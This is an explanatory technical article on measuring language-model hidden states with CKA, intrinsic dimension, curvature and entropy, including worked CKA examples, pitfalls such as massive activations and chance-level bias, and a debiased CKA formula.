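# Measuring language-model representations with CKA, intrinsic dimension, curvature and entropy

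## Hidden states and the four measurements

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. Almost all of them today are transformers, which turn a text into lists of numbers and revise those lists through a stack of layers before predicting. Anyone with access to a model's weights can read the lists at every layer. The lists are long, and a single number in them rarely has an obvious meaning, so researchers summarise their geometry by measuring how the lists for different texts lie relative to one another, how many independent ways they vary, and how they change from one word to the next. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), intrinsic dimension, curvature and entropy are four families of such summaries. Researchers have used them to compare models, to describe how a model organises what it has learned, and to predict when it will be unsure or wrong.

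### From a text to hidden states

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) runs the unfinished sentence "The Space Needle is in the city of" through GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. The sentence becomes nine tokens, with "Needle" split in two: The, Space, Need, le, is, in, the, city, of. The model has a table with one row of learned numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and it begins by looking up the rows for these nine tokens. From then on, it keeps one vector per token.

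Each layer then does two things. Its attention block gathers information for each token from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, and its feed-forward block, a small network, transforms each token's vector separately. Neither block overwrites what was there. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the whole computation as a series of additions to a running vector:

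new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

A hidden state is the vector for one token after one layer. The Space Needle sentence has 9 tokens and GPT-J has 28 layers, so the sentence produces 9 × 28 = 252 hidden states. All hidden states in a given model have the same length, which is 1,600 numbers in GPT-2 XL and 2,560 in Pythia-2.8B, two older open models often used in this literature.

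To predict the next token, the model takes the hidden state of the last token after the last layer, rescales it, and multiplies it by a matrix that produces one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. For the Space Needle sentence, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. This probability is computed from the vector for "of", the last token. The other eight tokens affect it only through what the attention blocks added to that vector.

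Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state for "Need" does not depend on the words after it. Only the last position can draw on the entire text, so *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) treats it as the natural place to look for any computation that depends on the full input. Many studies also use the last token's hidden state to represent the whole text.

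### From hidden states to a matrix

A single text yields only one last-token state per layer, and one point has no shape to measure, so the usual approach is to collect states from many texts. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, ran each through a model, and stacked the last-token states from a given layer into a matrix. Each row is an input, and each column is a coordinate of the hidden state. For a model of Pythia-2.8B's width, the matrix has 1,000 rows and 2,560 columns. Its rows form a cloud across texts, with 1,000 points in a 2,560-dimensional space.

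The nine hidden states of the Space Needle sentence at a single layer, such as layer 10, also form a matrix, with nine rows. This is a cloud within a text, and the order of its rows matters. The same formula can be applied to both kinds of matrix, but the result describes how a model separates passages from one another for a cloud across texts, and how it spreads out the tokens of one passage for a cloud within a text.

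Each column is a coordinate, and coordinate 17 in one model has no connection with coordinate 17 in another. Models of different widths also have different numbers of coordinates. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that researchers usually regard the numbering of coordinates as arbitrary, and that rotating a whole cloud of points changes no distance or angle between them. Most measurements therefore use relations between rows. These are often recorded in a Gram matrix, a table of the inner products between every pair of points. With 1,000 passages, the table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns whatever the width of the model, so tables from two different models can be compared entry by entry.

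### The four measurements

CKA measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similarly two clouds of hidden states arrange the same inputs. The clouds can come from two layers or two models. As Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, CKA first measures how similar each pair of inputs is within each cloud, then compares the two sets of similarities. If both models place passages about birds close together and far from passages about tax law, that raises the score, even if they use different coordinates.

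Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which a cloud of points varies. A point on a rolled-up sheet of paper needs three coordinates to locate it in a room but only two to locate it on the sheet, so the sheet's intrinsic dimension is two. Counting principal components, the straight directions along which a cloud varies most, would give three. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) therefore pairs such a count with an estimate of local dimension that can detect curved structure.

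The hidden states of one text at one layer form a path from token to token, and curvature is the angle by which the path turns between one step and the next. Nine tokens give eight steps and seven angles. If the path is straight, every angle is zero.

Entropy measures how evenly something is spread, and the literature uses the word for several different quantities. Matrix-based entropy measures how evenly a cloud's variation is spread across directions, and is low when a few directions hold most of it. Output entropy measures how evenly the model's probability is spread across possible next tokens. It is low when one token has most of the probability, as "Seattle" does, and reaches 10 bits when 1,024 tokens are equally likely and the rest are impossible. Layer-readout entropy is the entropy of next-token probabilities obtained from an intermediate layer. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer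 Inference* (2024) describes how to obtain them by decoding that layer as if it were the last. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) caution in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* that intermediate hidden states may be misaligned with the final readout.

All four ideas are older than language models. CKA has two roots. One is in psychology, where Shepard and Chipman in 1970 compared the relations among objects across two representations of them, as *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) recounts. Neuroscientists built representational similarity analysis on the same idea in 2008. It describes a brain region by a table of the dissimilarities between its responses to each pair of stimuli. Researchers can compare these tables without matching individual neurons or patches of tissue across brains,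 as *Representational geometry* explains. The other root is kernel alignment, a machine-learning method from 2002, and Kornblith and colleagues combined the two for neural networks. Intrinsic dimension comes from statistics and signal analysis. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) credits the definition to Bennett in 1969, and statisticians later devised the estimators based on neighbouring points that language-model studies now use. Curvature comes from the study of vision. Hénaff and colleagues reported in 2019 that the human visual system straightens the path traced by successive frames of a video, which makes the next frame easier to extrapolate, and Hosseini and Fedorenko applied the measurement to language models in 2023. Entropy is Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty from the 1940s. Its matrix-based form is closely related to effective rank, a count of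 the directions a cloud of points effectively uses, which *Layer by Layer* (2025) takes from a 2007 paper by Roy and Vetterli.

### Knowledge structure and behaviour

The four measurements can tell us about knowledge structure only by showing which inputs a model represents similarly, and at what depth in the network. They don't show which facts the model has learned. For example, two models with a CKA score of 0.8 could both wrongly place the Space Needle in Paris. But if sentences about Seattle landmarks were scattered at layer 3 and bunched together at layer 20, we would learn that the model represents them as similar by layer 20.

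To look for a particular piece of information, researchers more often use a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes hidden states as input. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, one collects hidden states for positive and negative sentences, trains a classifier to separate them with a flat boundary, and tests it on new sentences. High accuracy suggests that the hidden states contain information about sentiment, but it might also mean that the probe has learned the task itself. One check is to repeat the procedure with randomised data and see how accurate the probe still is. Even a sound probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the example of refusal in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If hidden states at some layer predict which prompts a model will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that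 layer, but this doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because something in an earlier layer could be causing both those hidden states and the refusal.

Behaviour here means a model's accuracy on tasks, its uncertainty about the next token, how closely its outputs agree with another model's, how it acts in games with other models, and how far its outputs shift when it is trained further. Output entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, so it is both one of the measurements and a form of behaviour. A correlation between curvature and output entropy therefore links a model's hidden states to its outputs, whereas a correlation between curvature and matrix-based entropy links two descriptions of the hidden states.

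Klabunde and colleagues point out that seemingly similar representations can yield different outputs and that similar outputs can arise from different representations. If two models behave differently, however, their hidden states must differ at some layer, unless the final readout accounts for the whole difference. Muttenthaler and colleagues report cases in which closer alignment of representations did not bring better performance or better-aligned behaviour. Experiments therefore have to establish any link between a geometric score and behaviour, and these experiments vary a good deal in strength.

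### Three grades of evidence

The weakest grade of evidence is a correlation with behaviour. A stronger one is a prediction on held-out cases that beats simpler predictors. The strongest is an intervention, a deliberate change to hidden states or training, made to see whether the output changes. The scheme adapts the causal ladder that Joshi and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, on which evidence that things occur together cannot by itself justify a claim about what would happen if someone changed one of them. Correlation and held-out prediction both sit on Pearl's bottom rung, but the scheme separates them because many quantities inside a network correlate with many outputs, so a new measurement needs to predict better than simpler ones.

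King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, provide all three grades in a single study. They found that the more sharply a text's path had bent over recent tokens, the higher the model's output entropy tended to be. The effect was small, with a correlation that peaked at about 0.15, or roughly 2% of the variance. However, they fitted on nine tenths of the data and tested on the remaining tenth, and at the layers where paths are straightest, curvature predicted entropy better than two simpler quantities, the length of the vectors and the length of the steps between them.

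Many studies fall between the two lower grades. Potter and colleagues found that pairs of models with higher CKA scores cooperated better in games, and the association persisted when they adjusted for model size, shared model family, shared tokeniser and differences in benchmark performance. These adjustments rule out some other explanations, but the regression described the same 276 pairs it was fitted to, so the result is still a correlation.

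Hase and colleagues intervened on the Space Needle sentence by adding random noise to the initial vectors of the four tokens that name the landmark, which lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then reran the noisy sentence with clean feed-forward outputs restored at one token across ten adjacent layers, and measured how much of the probability returned. Meng, Bau and colleagues had devised the procedure in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), where they applied it to single hidden states in GPT-2 XL. Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points, and restoring one hidden state, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points.

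Hase and colleagues found that restoration results barely help predict how well an edit to a fact will work in GPT-J. They edited 652 facts at various layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in how well the edits worked, and adding the restoration results raised the figure to 94.8%. An intervention supports a claim about the change made and the output measured. Related claims, such as where a fact is stored or where to edit it, need their own experiments.

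Curvature is also difficult to test because researchers can change it only by moving hidden states, which changes much else. King and colleagues therefore compared several kinds of perturbation, all the same size relative to the local step of the path. Output entropy rose and fell with curvature when the perturbations lay along directions in which the path was already moving, but showed no reliable relation to curvature when they pointed elsewhere. General disturbance would not produce that pattern. However, a perturbation along the path also changes where the path is heading, so those directions may affect entropy for some reason other than curvature.

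## Choosing the texts, token positions and layers

All four measurements start from a matrix of hidden states. To build it, a researcher decides which texts to run, which tokens to keep, which layer to read and whether to rescale the vectors. These decisions can change a finding or even reverse it.

### Across texts or within a text

Researchers can study how a model tells inputs apart with a cloud of points taken across many texts. To study a single prompt, they can take the points from the tokens within it, provided it is long enough. In *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) used prompts of 1,024 tokens, and they consider intrinsic-dimension estimates reliable only with roughly 500 tokens or more.

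The same model can look different depending on which of the two clouds is measured. One example is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, ran 10,000 WikiText prompts through three models and averaged the cosine similarity between the last-token states of different prompts. The average stayed roughly flat across the layers, at about 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and about 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B. Viswanathan and colleagues instead averaged over pairs of tokens from the same prompt in Llama 3 8B, and found that the similarity rose with depth. Schulte and Rügamer expect this rise because the tokens of one prompt influence one another at every layer, while last-token states from different prompts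 do not.

Those two results come from different texts and slightly different versions of Llama. Viswanathan and colleagues also compared the two clouds in one model, by shuffling tokens. Shuffling raised the estimated intrinsic dimension within a prompt, on average over 2,244 prompts, but lowered the estimate for last-token states across the same prompts. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because they shuffled all 1,024 tokens in one case and a 20-token stretch in the other. Even so, any claim that shuffling raises a model's intrinsic dimension has to specify the cloud. The estimates also differ in size, at around 10 within a prompt and around 40 across prompts.

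### The last token or an average

To build a cloud across texts, the researcher has to reduce each text to one vector. The last-token state is a common choice because it alone can draw on the entire text. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), for example, compares 14 models at the last input token. But this vector also depends heavily on the final word. In models that don't add position information before the first layer, two texts that end in the same token have identical last-token vectors at that stage. Repeated final words can also distort an intrinsic-dimension estimate.

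Averaging the hidden states of all tokens makes the result depend less on the text's ending. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) justifies this choice by citing earlier work in which such averages captured meaning about as well as dedicated embedding models, which turn a text into one vector. However, the average mixes hidden states computed from nearly the whole text with others computed from only two or three words. Averaging makes most sense for studying what a text is about, and for comparisons that include models such as BERT, in which every token attends to the whole text and the last one has no special role.

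Neither choice is right for every purpose, and using both takes little compute. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) used both for the language models in *ReSi*, their benchmark of 24 similarity measures.

### Massive activations

In some hidden states, a few coordinates are thousands of times larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, named these values massive activations and loosely defined them as having a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622, against a median of 0.2. Massive activations in this model always occurred in the same two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they occurred only at the first token, while in Mixtral-8x7B they also occurred at other punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of".

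Massive activations arise abruptly. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear at layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30, and then shrink. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them mainly to the feed-forward block of one layer. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single coordinate of that block's input, fixed for each model, controls whether a token develops them.

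Massive activations can make one token dominate the cloud of token vectors from a single text. As a rough calculation, if all 4,096 coordinates of a LLaMA2-7B hidden state had the median magnitude, the vector would have a length of about 13. A token with the largest massive activation has a length of at least 2,622. In a prompt of 1,024 tokens, that one token would account for more than nine tenths of the total squared length. CKA and matrix-based entropy are both computed from inner products, so this token would dominate both, and the entropy would be very low. An intrinsic-dimension estimate based on near neighbours would hardly change, because one remote point is not a near neighbour of any other point. Curvature would change at a few angles. For example, if a full stop in mid-text has a massive activation, the path moves far out to that token and then turns straight back.

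Extremely large values can also distort a cloud built from one point per text. In LLaMA2-7B, the last-token state is massive when a one-sentence text ends in its first full stop, so a collection in which only some texts end that way could split into two distant groups. If each point is instead an average over the text's tokens, the distortion depends on the text's length. A single value of 2,622 adds about 52 to one coordinate of the average over 50 tokens but only 13 over 200 tokens, so texts of different lengths would look different mainly because of their length.

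Deleting massive activations harms the model's performance. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. When they instead set each one to its average over 100 texts, accuracy didn't change. The model's computation therefore depends heavily on these values, even though they contain almost no information about the particular text.

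It is therefore useful to report results both with and without massive activations. The full vectors are what the model uses, but removing the massive activations shows how the remaining coordinates vary. If the two results agree, massive activations do not explain the finding. One can remove them by dropping the affected tokens or coordinates from the saved matrix, since zeroing them while the model is running would disrupt every later layer.

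Results can also depend on whether the software puts a special beginning-of-sequence token in front of the text. *House of Cards* (2024) found that without this token, Mistral-7B had massive activations at the first full stop and not at the first token of the text. With it, the massive activations moved from the full stop to the beginning-of-sequence token. Leaving that token out of the matrix then removes most of the problem, but leaving out the first token of a text without it would not.

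### Before or after normalisation

In most current models, each attention and feed-forward block takes a normalised copy of the running vector as input. Normalisation divides the vector by a measure of its size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. Some versions subtract the vector's mean first. A researcher can record either the running vector, as Viswanathan and colleagues did, or the normalised copy.

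The running vector shows what the layers have accumulated. It also keeps its length, which tends to grow with depth and can affect distance-based measurements. The normalised copy is closer to what the next block uses. Normalisation also reduces the effect of massive activations, since a token vector with a length in the thousands ends up about as long as the others, although it still points in an unusual direction. A CKA score stays the same when the whole cloud is rescaled by one factor, but it can change under normalisation, which rescales each vector by a different amount.

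The last layer needs separate treatment because many models apply a final normalisation between it and the readout. If the recorded states include this step, the last point of a layer profile is computed from normalised vectors and all the earlier points from unnormalised ones. A sudden jump at the last layer may then come from the normalisation alone. For this reason, Schulte and Rügamer leave the last layer out of most of their plots and put the full results in an appendix. Recording the last layer before the final normalisation, or normalising every layer in the same way, would also solve the problem.

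Researchers who compare whole models must also decide how to combine results across layers. Potter and colleagues computed CKA between every layer of one model and every layer of the other, then summarised the grid with both a plain average and an average taken after matching each layer with its most similar counterpart. Two Gemma models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, scored 0.106 on the plain average and 0.288 on the matched one. A model compared with itself scores below 1 on the plain average because its early layers differ from its late ones. Phi-4, for example, scored 0.92 against itself.

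### Which texts

A similarity score describes two models on a particular set of inputs. The best evidence on how far it carries over to other inputs comes from vision. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2024) computed CKA for every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets. They then checked whether the pairs that scored high on one dataset also scored high on another. The correlation averaged 0.756, so the ordering of pairs mostly carried over, but with many exceptions. The orderings on aircraft and medical images matched those on other datasets least. On datasets confined to one domain, models with similar representations also had similar accuracy, but on ImageNet, a broad collection of photographs, many pairs of accurate models had low similarity.

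Language models show the same dependence. Potter and colleagues computed CKA on four sets of texts and found relatively low agreement between the scores from WikiText and those from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Wu and Khosla (2026) tested this more directly in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*. They compared 16 models using representational similarity analysis instead of CKA, scoring each pair by the rank correlation between the two models' tables of dissimilarities.

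The score averaged 0.48 over a varied set of sentences. It fell to 0.33 over sentences that shared one grammatical form but differed in content. In a separate experiment, natural sentences scored highest, lists of real words scored 0.38, and lists of made-up words scored 0.31. Agreement on made-up words can hardly reflect a shared understanding of meaning, so part of any score on ordinary text may come from something more superficial.

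Another weakness of a varied sample is that most pairs of texts in it differ in topic. Two models can both place texts about birds far from texts about tax law, yet differ on all finer distinctions. On web text, Wu and Khosla found a score of about 0.53 over all pairs but only about 0.10 when they counted just the closest neighbours. Topic is not the whole explanation, though, because the score among paraphrases of a single sentence was 0.50, about the same as for the varied set.

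Claims should therefore be limited to the kind of text measured. A high similarity score on WikiText supports the claim that two models represent Wikipedia passages similarly, but not that they represent the world similarly. To support the broader claim, researchers should repeat the measurement on several dissimilar collections and include texts that differ only in the distinction of interest. For example, a test of whether two models treat negation alike needs otherwise identical sentences with and without negation.

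### Models with different tokenisers

A tokeniser that kept "Needle" whole would split the Space Needle sentence into eight tokens instead of GPT-J's nine. CKA could not then compare the two matrices, because their rows must represent the same inputs in the same order.

The simplest way to compare models with different tokenisers is to use one vector per text, either the last-token state or an average over tokens. Potter and colleagues could compare 23 models from eight families because they used last-token states. These states still don't correspond exactly, because the last token may be a whole word in one model and part of a word in another. To compare two models token by token, one can keep only the positions where a word ends in both tokenisations, so that each pair of rows has the same preceding text.

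Measurements that give one number per text, such as intrinsic dimension within a prompt, don't need matching rows, but they can depend on the number of tokens. Viswanathan and colleagues kept only prompts with at least 1,024 tokens under every model's tokeniser and cut them all to 1,024. This equalises the number of points, but 1,024 tokens may cover more of a document in one model than in another, and the filter removes every short prompt.

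### What to report

For another person to repeat a measurement, a report must state:

- the exact model version, and whether it is a base model or one with further training
- the source of the texts, how many there are, how the researcher selected them, and where each one starts and stops
- the tokeniser, any prompt template, and whether the software added a beginning-of-sequence marker
- whether the cloud is across texts or within a text, with the number of points and the width of the vectors, since CKA can be misleading when points are few relative to width
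- which token stands for each text or, for an average, which tokens it includes and whether it leaves out special markers and padding
- which layers the measurement uses, whether layer 0 means the initial vectors or the first layer's output, and how any summary combines layers
- whether the states come from before or after normalisation, and what happened to the last layer
- where massive activations occur, by what definition, and the results with and without them
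- any further processing, such as subtracting the mean of each column, which CKA requires
- the software and its settings, including the neighbourhood scale for an intrinsic-dimension estimate
- what the error bars cover: different texts, different models or repeated random samples

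## Comparing two sets of hidden states with CKA

CKA compares two matrices of hidden states whose corresponding rows come from the same texts. An example with four inputs is small enough to calculate by hand, and it shows why a score is often high or low for reasons the word "similarity" doesn't suggest.

### The formula

Call the two matrices X and Y, each with n rows. Linear CKA, the usual version, takes three steps:

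1. Subtract from every column its own mean, which moves the centre of each cloud to the origin.
2. Form the Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Entry K_ij is the inner product of texts i and j in the first cloud. It is large and positive when the two vectors point the same way from the centre, and negative when they point in opposite ways.
3. Multiply K and L entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the size of each table, where size means the square root of the sum of squared entries.

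CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / (√Σ K_ij² × √Σ L_ij²)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as lists of n² numbers. It equals 1 when one table is a positive multiple of the other. It cannot be negative, because the numerator equals the sum of squared inner products between every column of X and every column of Y. Statisticians have called the same quantity the RV coefficient since 1976.

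Kornblith and colleagues also define versions of CKA that replace the inner product with another measure of closeness. The most common replacement is the RBF kernel, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between two points grows. Its bandwidth sets how fast it falls, so a small bandwidth gives weight only to near neighbours. In most of their experiments the linear and RBF versions gave similar results, and most later work has used the linear one.

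### What changes the score and what does not

CKA stays the same if you rotate a set of hidden states, because rotation preserves every inner product, or if you multiply all of them by a constant, because the constant cancels in the division. Stretching the hidden states along one direction does change CKA.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, also ignores stretches, on the reasoning that the next layer's weights could undo them and leave the network's output unchanged. It finds the direction in each cloud along which the two sets of coordinates correlate best, then the next best pair, and so on, and averages the correlations. No invertible linear map changes the result. But Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure with this property cannot distinguish between clouds that have at least as many coordinates as there are inputs. With 1,000 passages and 2,560 coordinates,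 CCA would give every pair of models the same score.

The two methods are closely related. Let u_i be the inputs' positions along the i-th principal component of X, scaled to length one, and let λ_i be the variation along it. Let v_j and μ_j be the same for Y. Then

CKA = Σ λ_i μ_j (u_i · v_j)² / (√Σ λ_i² × √Σ μ_j²)

If we remove the weights λ and μ and divide by the number of directions in the cloud that has fewer, we get the mean squared canonical correlation. CKA is therefore a version of CCA that weights each direction in proportion to its variance.

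Mutual nearest neighbours is a third, simpler measure. The researcher chooses a number k, often 10, and finds each text's k closest texts in each cloud. The score is the fraction of neighbours that the two lists share, averaged over all texts. It depends only on the order of the distances.

### The layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA against other similarity measures on a problem with a known answer. They trained ten networks with the same design from different random starting points. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same depth. On 10-layer image classifiers, linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for the variants of CCA.

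The results for transformers were much less one-sided. The researchers trained ten English-to-German translation models and compared the 12 sublayers of their encoders over 75,804 tokens. Every method did far better than guessing, but the ranking depended on where in the sublayer the researchers recorded the vectors. Linear CKA was right 95.6% of the time just after the rescaling step of normalisation, but only 73.6% of the time after the sublayer's output was added to the running vector. At that second point, mean squared CCA was right 95.2% of the time and an RBF version of CKA was right 98.1% of the time. Most language-model studies record the running vector, so CKA's 99.3% on image networks is weak evidence that linear CKA is the best choice for those studies.

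### A worked example

Take four sentences: a plain statement about birds, a negated statement about birds, a plain statement about tax law and a negated one about tax law. Three features describe them:

- x = (1, 1, −1, −1) records the topic.
- y = (1, −1, 1, −1) records whether the sentence is negated.
- z = (1, −1, −1, 1) records something unrelated to either, such as whether the sentence ends in a full stop.

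Each feature has mean zero, and each pair has an inner product of zero, so no feature can predict another from a straight-line fit.

Suppose that one model represents only the topic, with the single column [x], and another represents topic and negation equally, with columns [x, y]. The Gram matrices are

K (from [x]):
| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
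| 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

L (from [x, y]):
| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The products of matching entries add up to 16. The size of K is √16 = 4 and the size of L is √32 ≈ 5.66, so CKA is 16 / (4 × 5.66) ≈ 0.71.

Now suppose the second model represents negation ten times as strongly, with columns [x, 10y]. The products still add up to 16, because the part of L that comes from y contributes nothing to the sum. But the size of L grows to about 400, and CKA falls to 0.01. A linear probe can still read the topic from the second model as easily as before, using only the first column.

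It is just as easy to produce the opposite error, a high CKA between models that share only one feature. Suppose one model holds [10z, x] and the other [10z, y]. Both represent the full stop (z), but the first also represents topic (x) and the second negation (y). The products add up to 160,000, each table has a size of about 400, and CKA is 0.9999.

| Clouds compared | Feature in common | CKA | Mean squared CCA |
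|---|---|---|---|
| [x] and [x, y] | x | 0.71 | 1 |
| [x] and [x, 10y] | x | 0.01 | 1 |
| [10z, x] and [10z, y] | z | 0.9999 | 0.5 |

The score depends most on the directions with the most variance. Multiplying a feature by 10 multiplies its variance by 100, and doing this in both models multiplies the feature's weight in the sum by 10,000. Comparing nearest neighbours doesn't avoid this problem. In the last pair of clouds, every sentence has the same nearest neighbour in both, because the full stop determines which sentences are close together.

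This weighting has a reasonable defence. Kornblith and colleagues found that the largest principal components were similar across networks trained from different starting points. In the last hidden layer of an image classifier with ten classes, two networks agreed on a subspace of about ten dimensions, so the high-variance directions there seem to have held what the task required. The defence is weaker for language models, because massive activations, which are nearly uninformative, can dominate the variance. Low-variance directions can also affect the output. Klabunde and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers deleted principal components from a network's representations, and CKA with the originals was still high when accuracy had fallen by more than 15%.

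A simple check is to remove the top few principal components from both clouds and recompute CKA. In the last row of the table, removing one component from each cloud lowers the score from 0.9999 to 0. Another option is to rescale every column to the same variance, which would give 0.5 in that row. Rescaling helps only when the dominant direction lies along a single coordinate, as it nearly does with massive activations.

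### Moving the score without changing the network

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how far this sensitivity goes. They take a cloud, leave a fraction ρ of its points in place (at most half), and slide the rest a distance c in one direction. As c grows, linear CKA between the original and altered clouds approaches

ρ/(1−ρ) × (‖mean of the unmoved points‖² / mean squared length of all points) × √D

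Here D is the participation ratio, (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i², which measures the effective number of directions in which the original cloud varies. It equals the full width when the cloud varies equally in all directions and 1 when all the variation is along one direction.

The formula also applies to a single outlier because, after centring, moving one point away from the other 9,999 has the same effect as moving the 9,999 away from it. The first factor is then about 0.0001. If the outlier started at a typical distance from the centre and D is 50, CKA ends up near 0.0007, even though the other 9,999 points have kept their positions relative to one another.

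They then tested this on an image classifier, using the last hidden layer's vectors for 10,000 training images. They fitted flat boundaries that separated the classes with about 91% accuracy, then moved a subset of the vectors in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries. CKA with the original vectors dropped to nearly 0, but the same boundaries still classified over 90% of the images correctly. Moving a single image's vector also lowered CKA, but they had to move it much further.

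In another experiment, the researchers retrained the network itself instead of editing saved vectors. One term in the objective kept the network's outputs close to the original ones, and another pushed the CKA scores between its layers towards a chosen pattern. The original network had an accuracy of 85.9%. Accuracy was 85.5% when they made all the layers look alike to CKA, and 85.4% when they made them look as different as possible. They could also make the grid of scores between layers depict a Christmas tree or a goblin while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy. When they plotted the retrained network's hidden states, they found that training had moved part of one class far away from everything else, which is the method in the theorem, although nobody had specified it.

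High CKA scores were also unreliable in their tests. In the early layers, a normally trained network had high CKA with a network trained on random labels and with an untrained one, though the three networks' filters looked nothing alike.

Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to discredit CKA, and that many applications may never encounter the problematic transformations. This is less reassuring for language models, where massive activations can move some hidden states far from the rest without anyone's intervention. Two models that differ in which tokens carry these activations could get a low CKA score for that reason alone.

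CKA may not reflect what networks do. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) report in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* that networks joined at a middle layer can perform well even where CKA differs.

### Scores that arise by chance

Two matrices of unrelated random numbers do not score 0. The cause is the diagonal of the Gram matrix, where each text meets itself.

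Suppose both clouds consist of independent noise with d coordinates, each of variance one. A vector's inner product with itself is then about d in both tables, so the n diagonal entries add about nd² to the sum of products. Off the diagonal, inner products are typically about √d in size with random signs, and their products with the other table's entries cancel. They do not cancel in the sizes of the tables, where everything is squared. Each sum of squares is about nd² from the diagonal plus n²d from the rest. The score is therefore about

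nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (d + n)

With 4,096 coordinates, two unrelated sets of noise have a CKA of about 0.80 on 1,000 inputs and 0.29 on 10,000. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 78,000 inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote a nearly identical formula that also covers sets of different widths.

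The problem remains when the two clouds are related. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) proved in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that when two noisy clouds share a signal, their measured CKA approaches 1 as width grows and the number of inputs stays fixed, whatever the true value. A pair of wide models can therefore have a higher measured CKA than a pair of narrow ones even if the underlying agreement is equal.

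Murphy and colleagues show how this can mislead. They compared two image classifiers with brain scans (fMRI) and magnetic recordings (MEG) of people looking at the same pictures. Ordinary CKA was well above zero and rose from layer to layer, which looks like evidence that the deeper layers resemble the brain. But when they shuffled the brain data so that each picture was paired with the response to a different one, the scores hardly changed for fMRI and did not change at all for MEG.

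The variance of hidden states is concentrated in some directions, which makes the chance level lower than it would be for isotropic noise. Repeating the argument above with unequal variances gives a chance level of roughly D / (D + n), where the participation ratio D replaces the width. On 1,000 texts, a 4,096-wide model whose hidden states have a participation ratio of 50 would score about 0.05 by chance, compared with 0.80 for isotropic noise. But D differs between models and layers, so a raw score of 0.3 could be far above chance for one pair of layers and below it for another. The approximation is also poor when there are extreme outliers. For both reasons, the researcher has to estimate the chance level from the hidden states themselves.

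### Debiased CKA

Since the diagonal causes the inflation, one remedy is to remove it. The sum in the numerator of CKA is, up to a constant, an estimate of a measure of statistical dependence called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Statisticians derived an unbiased estimate in 2007. One sets the diagonals of K and L to zero and computes

[ Σ K_ij L_ij + (Σ K_ij)(Σ L_ij) / ((n−1)(n−2)) − 2/(n−2) × Σ_i k_i l_i ] / (n(n−3))

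where k_i and l_i are the sums of row i in each table. The two extra terms do the centring. Debiased CKA uses this estimate for the numerator and for both sizes in the denominator. It can be slightly negative, and unrelated clouds score about 0.

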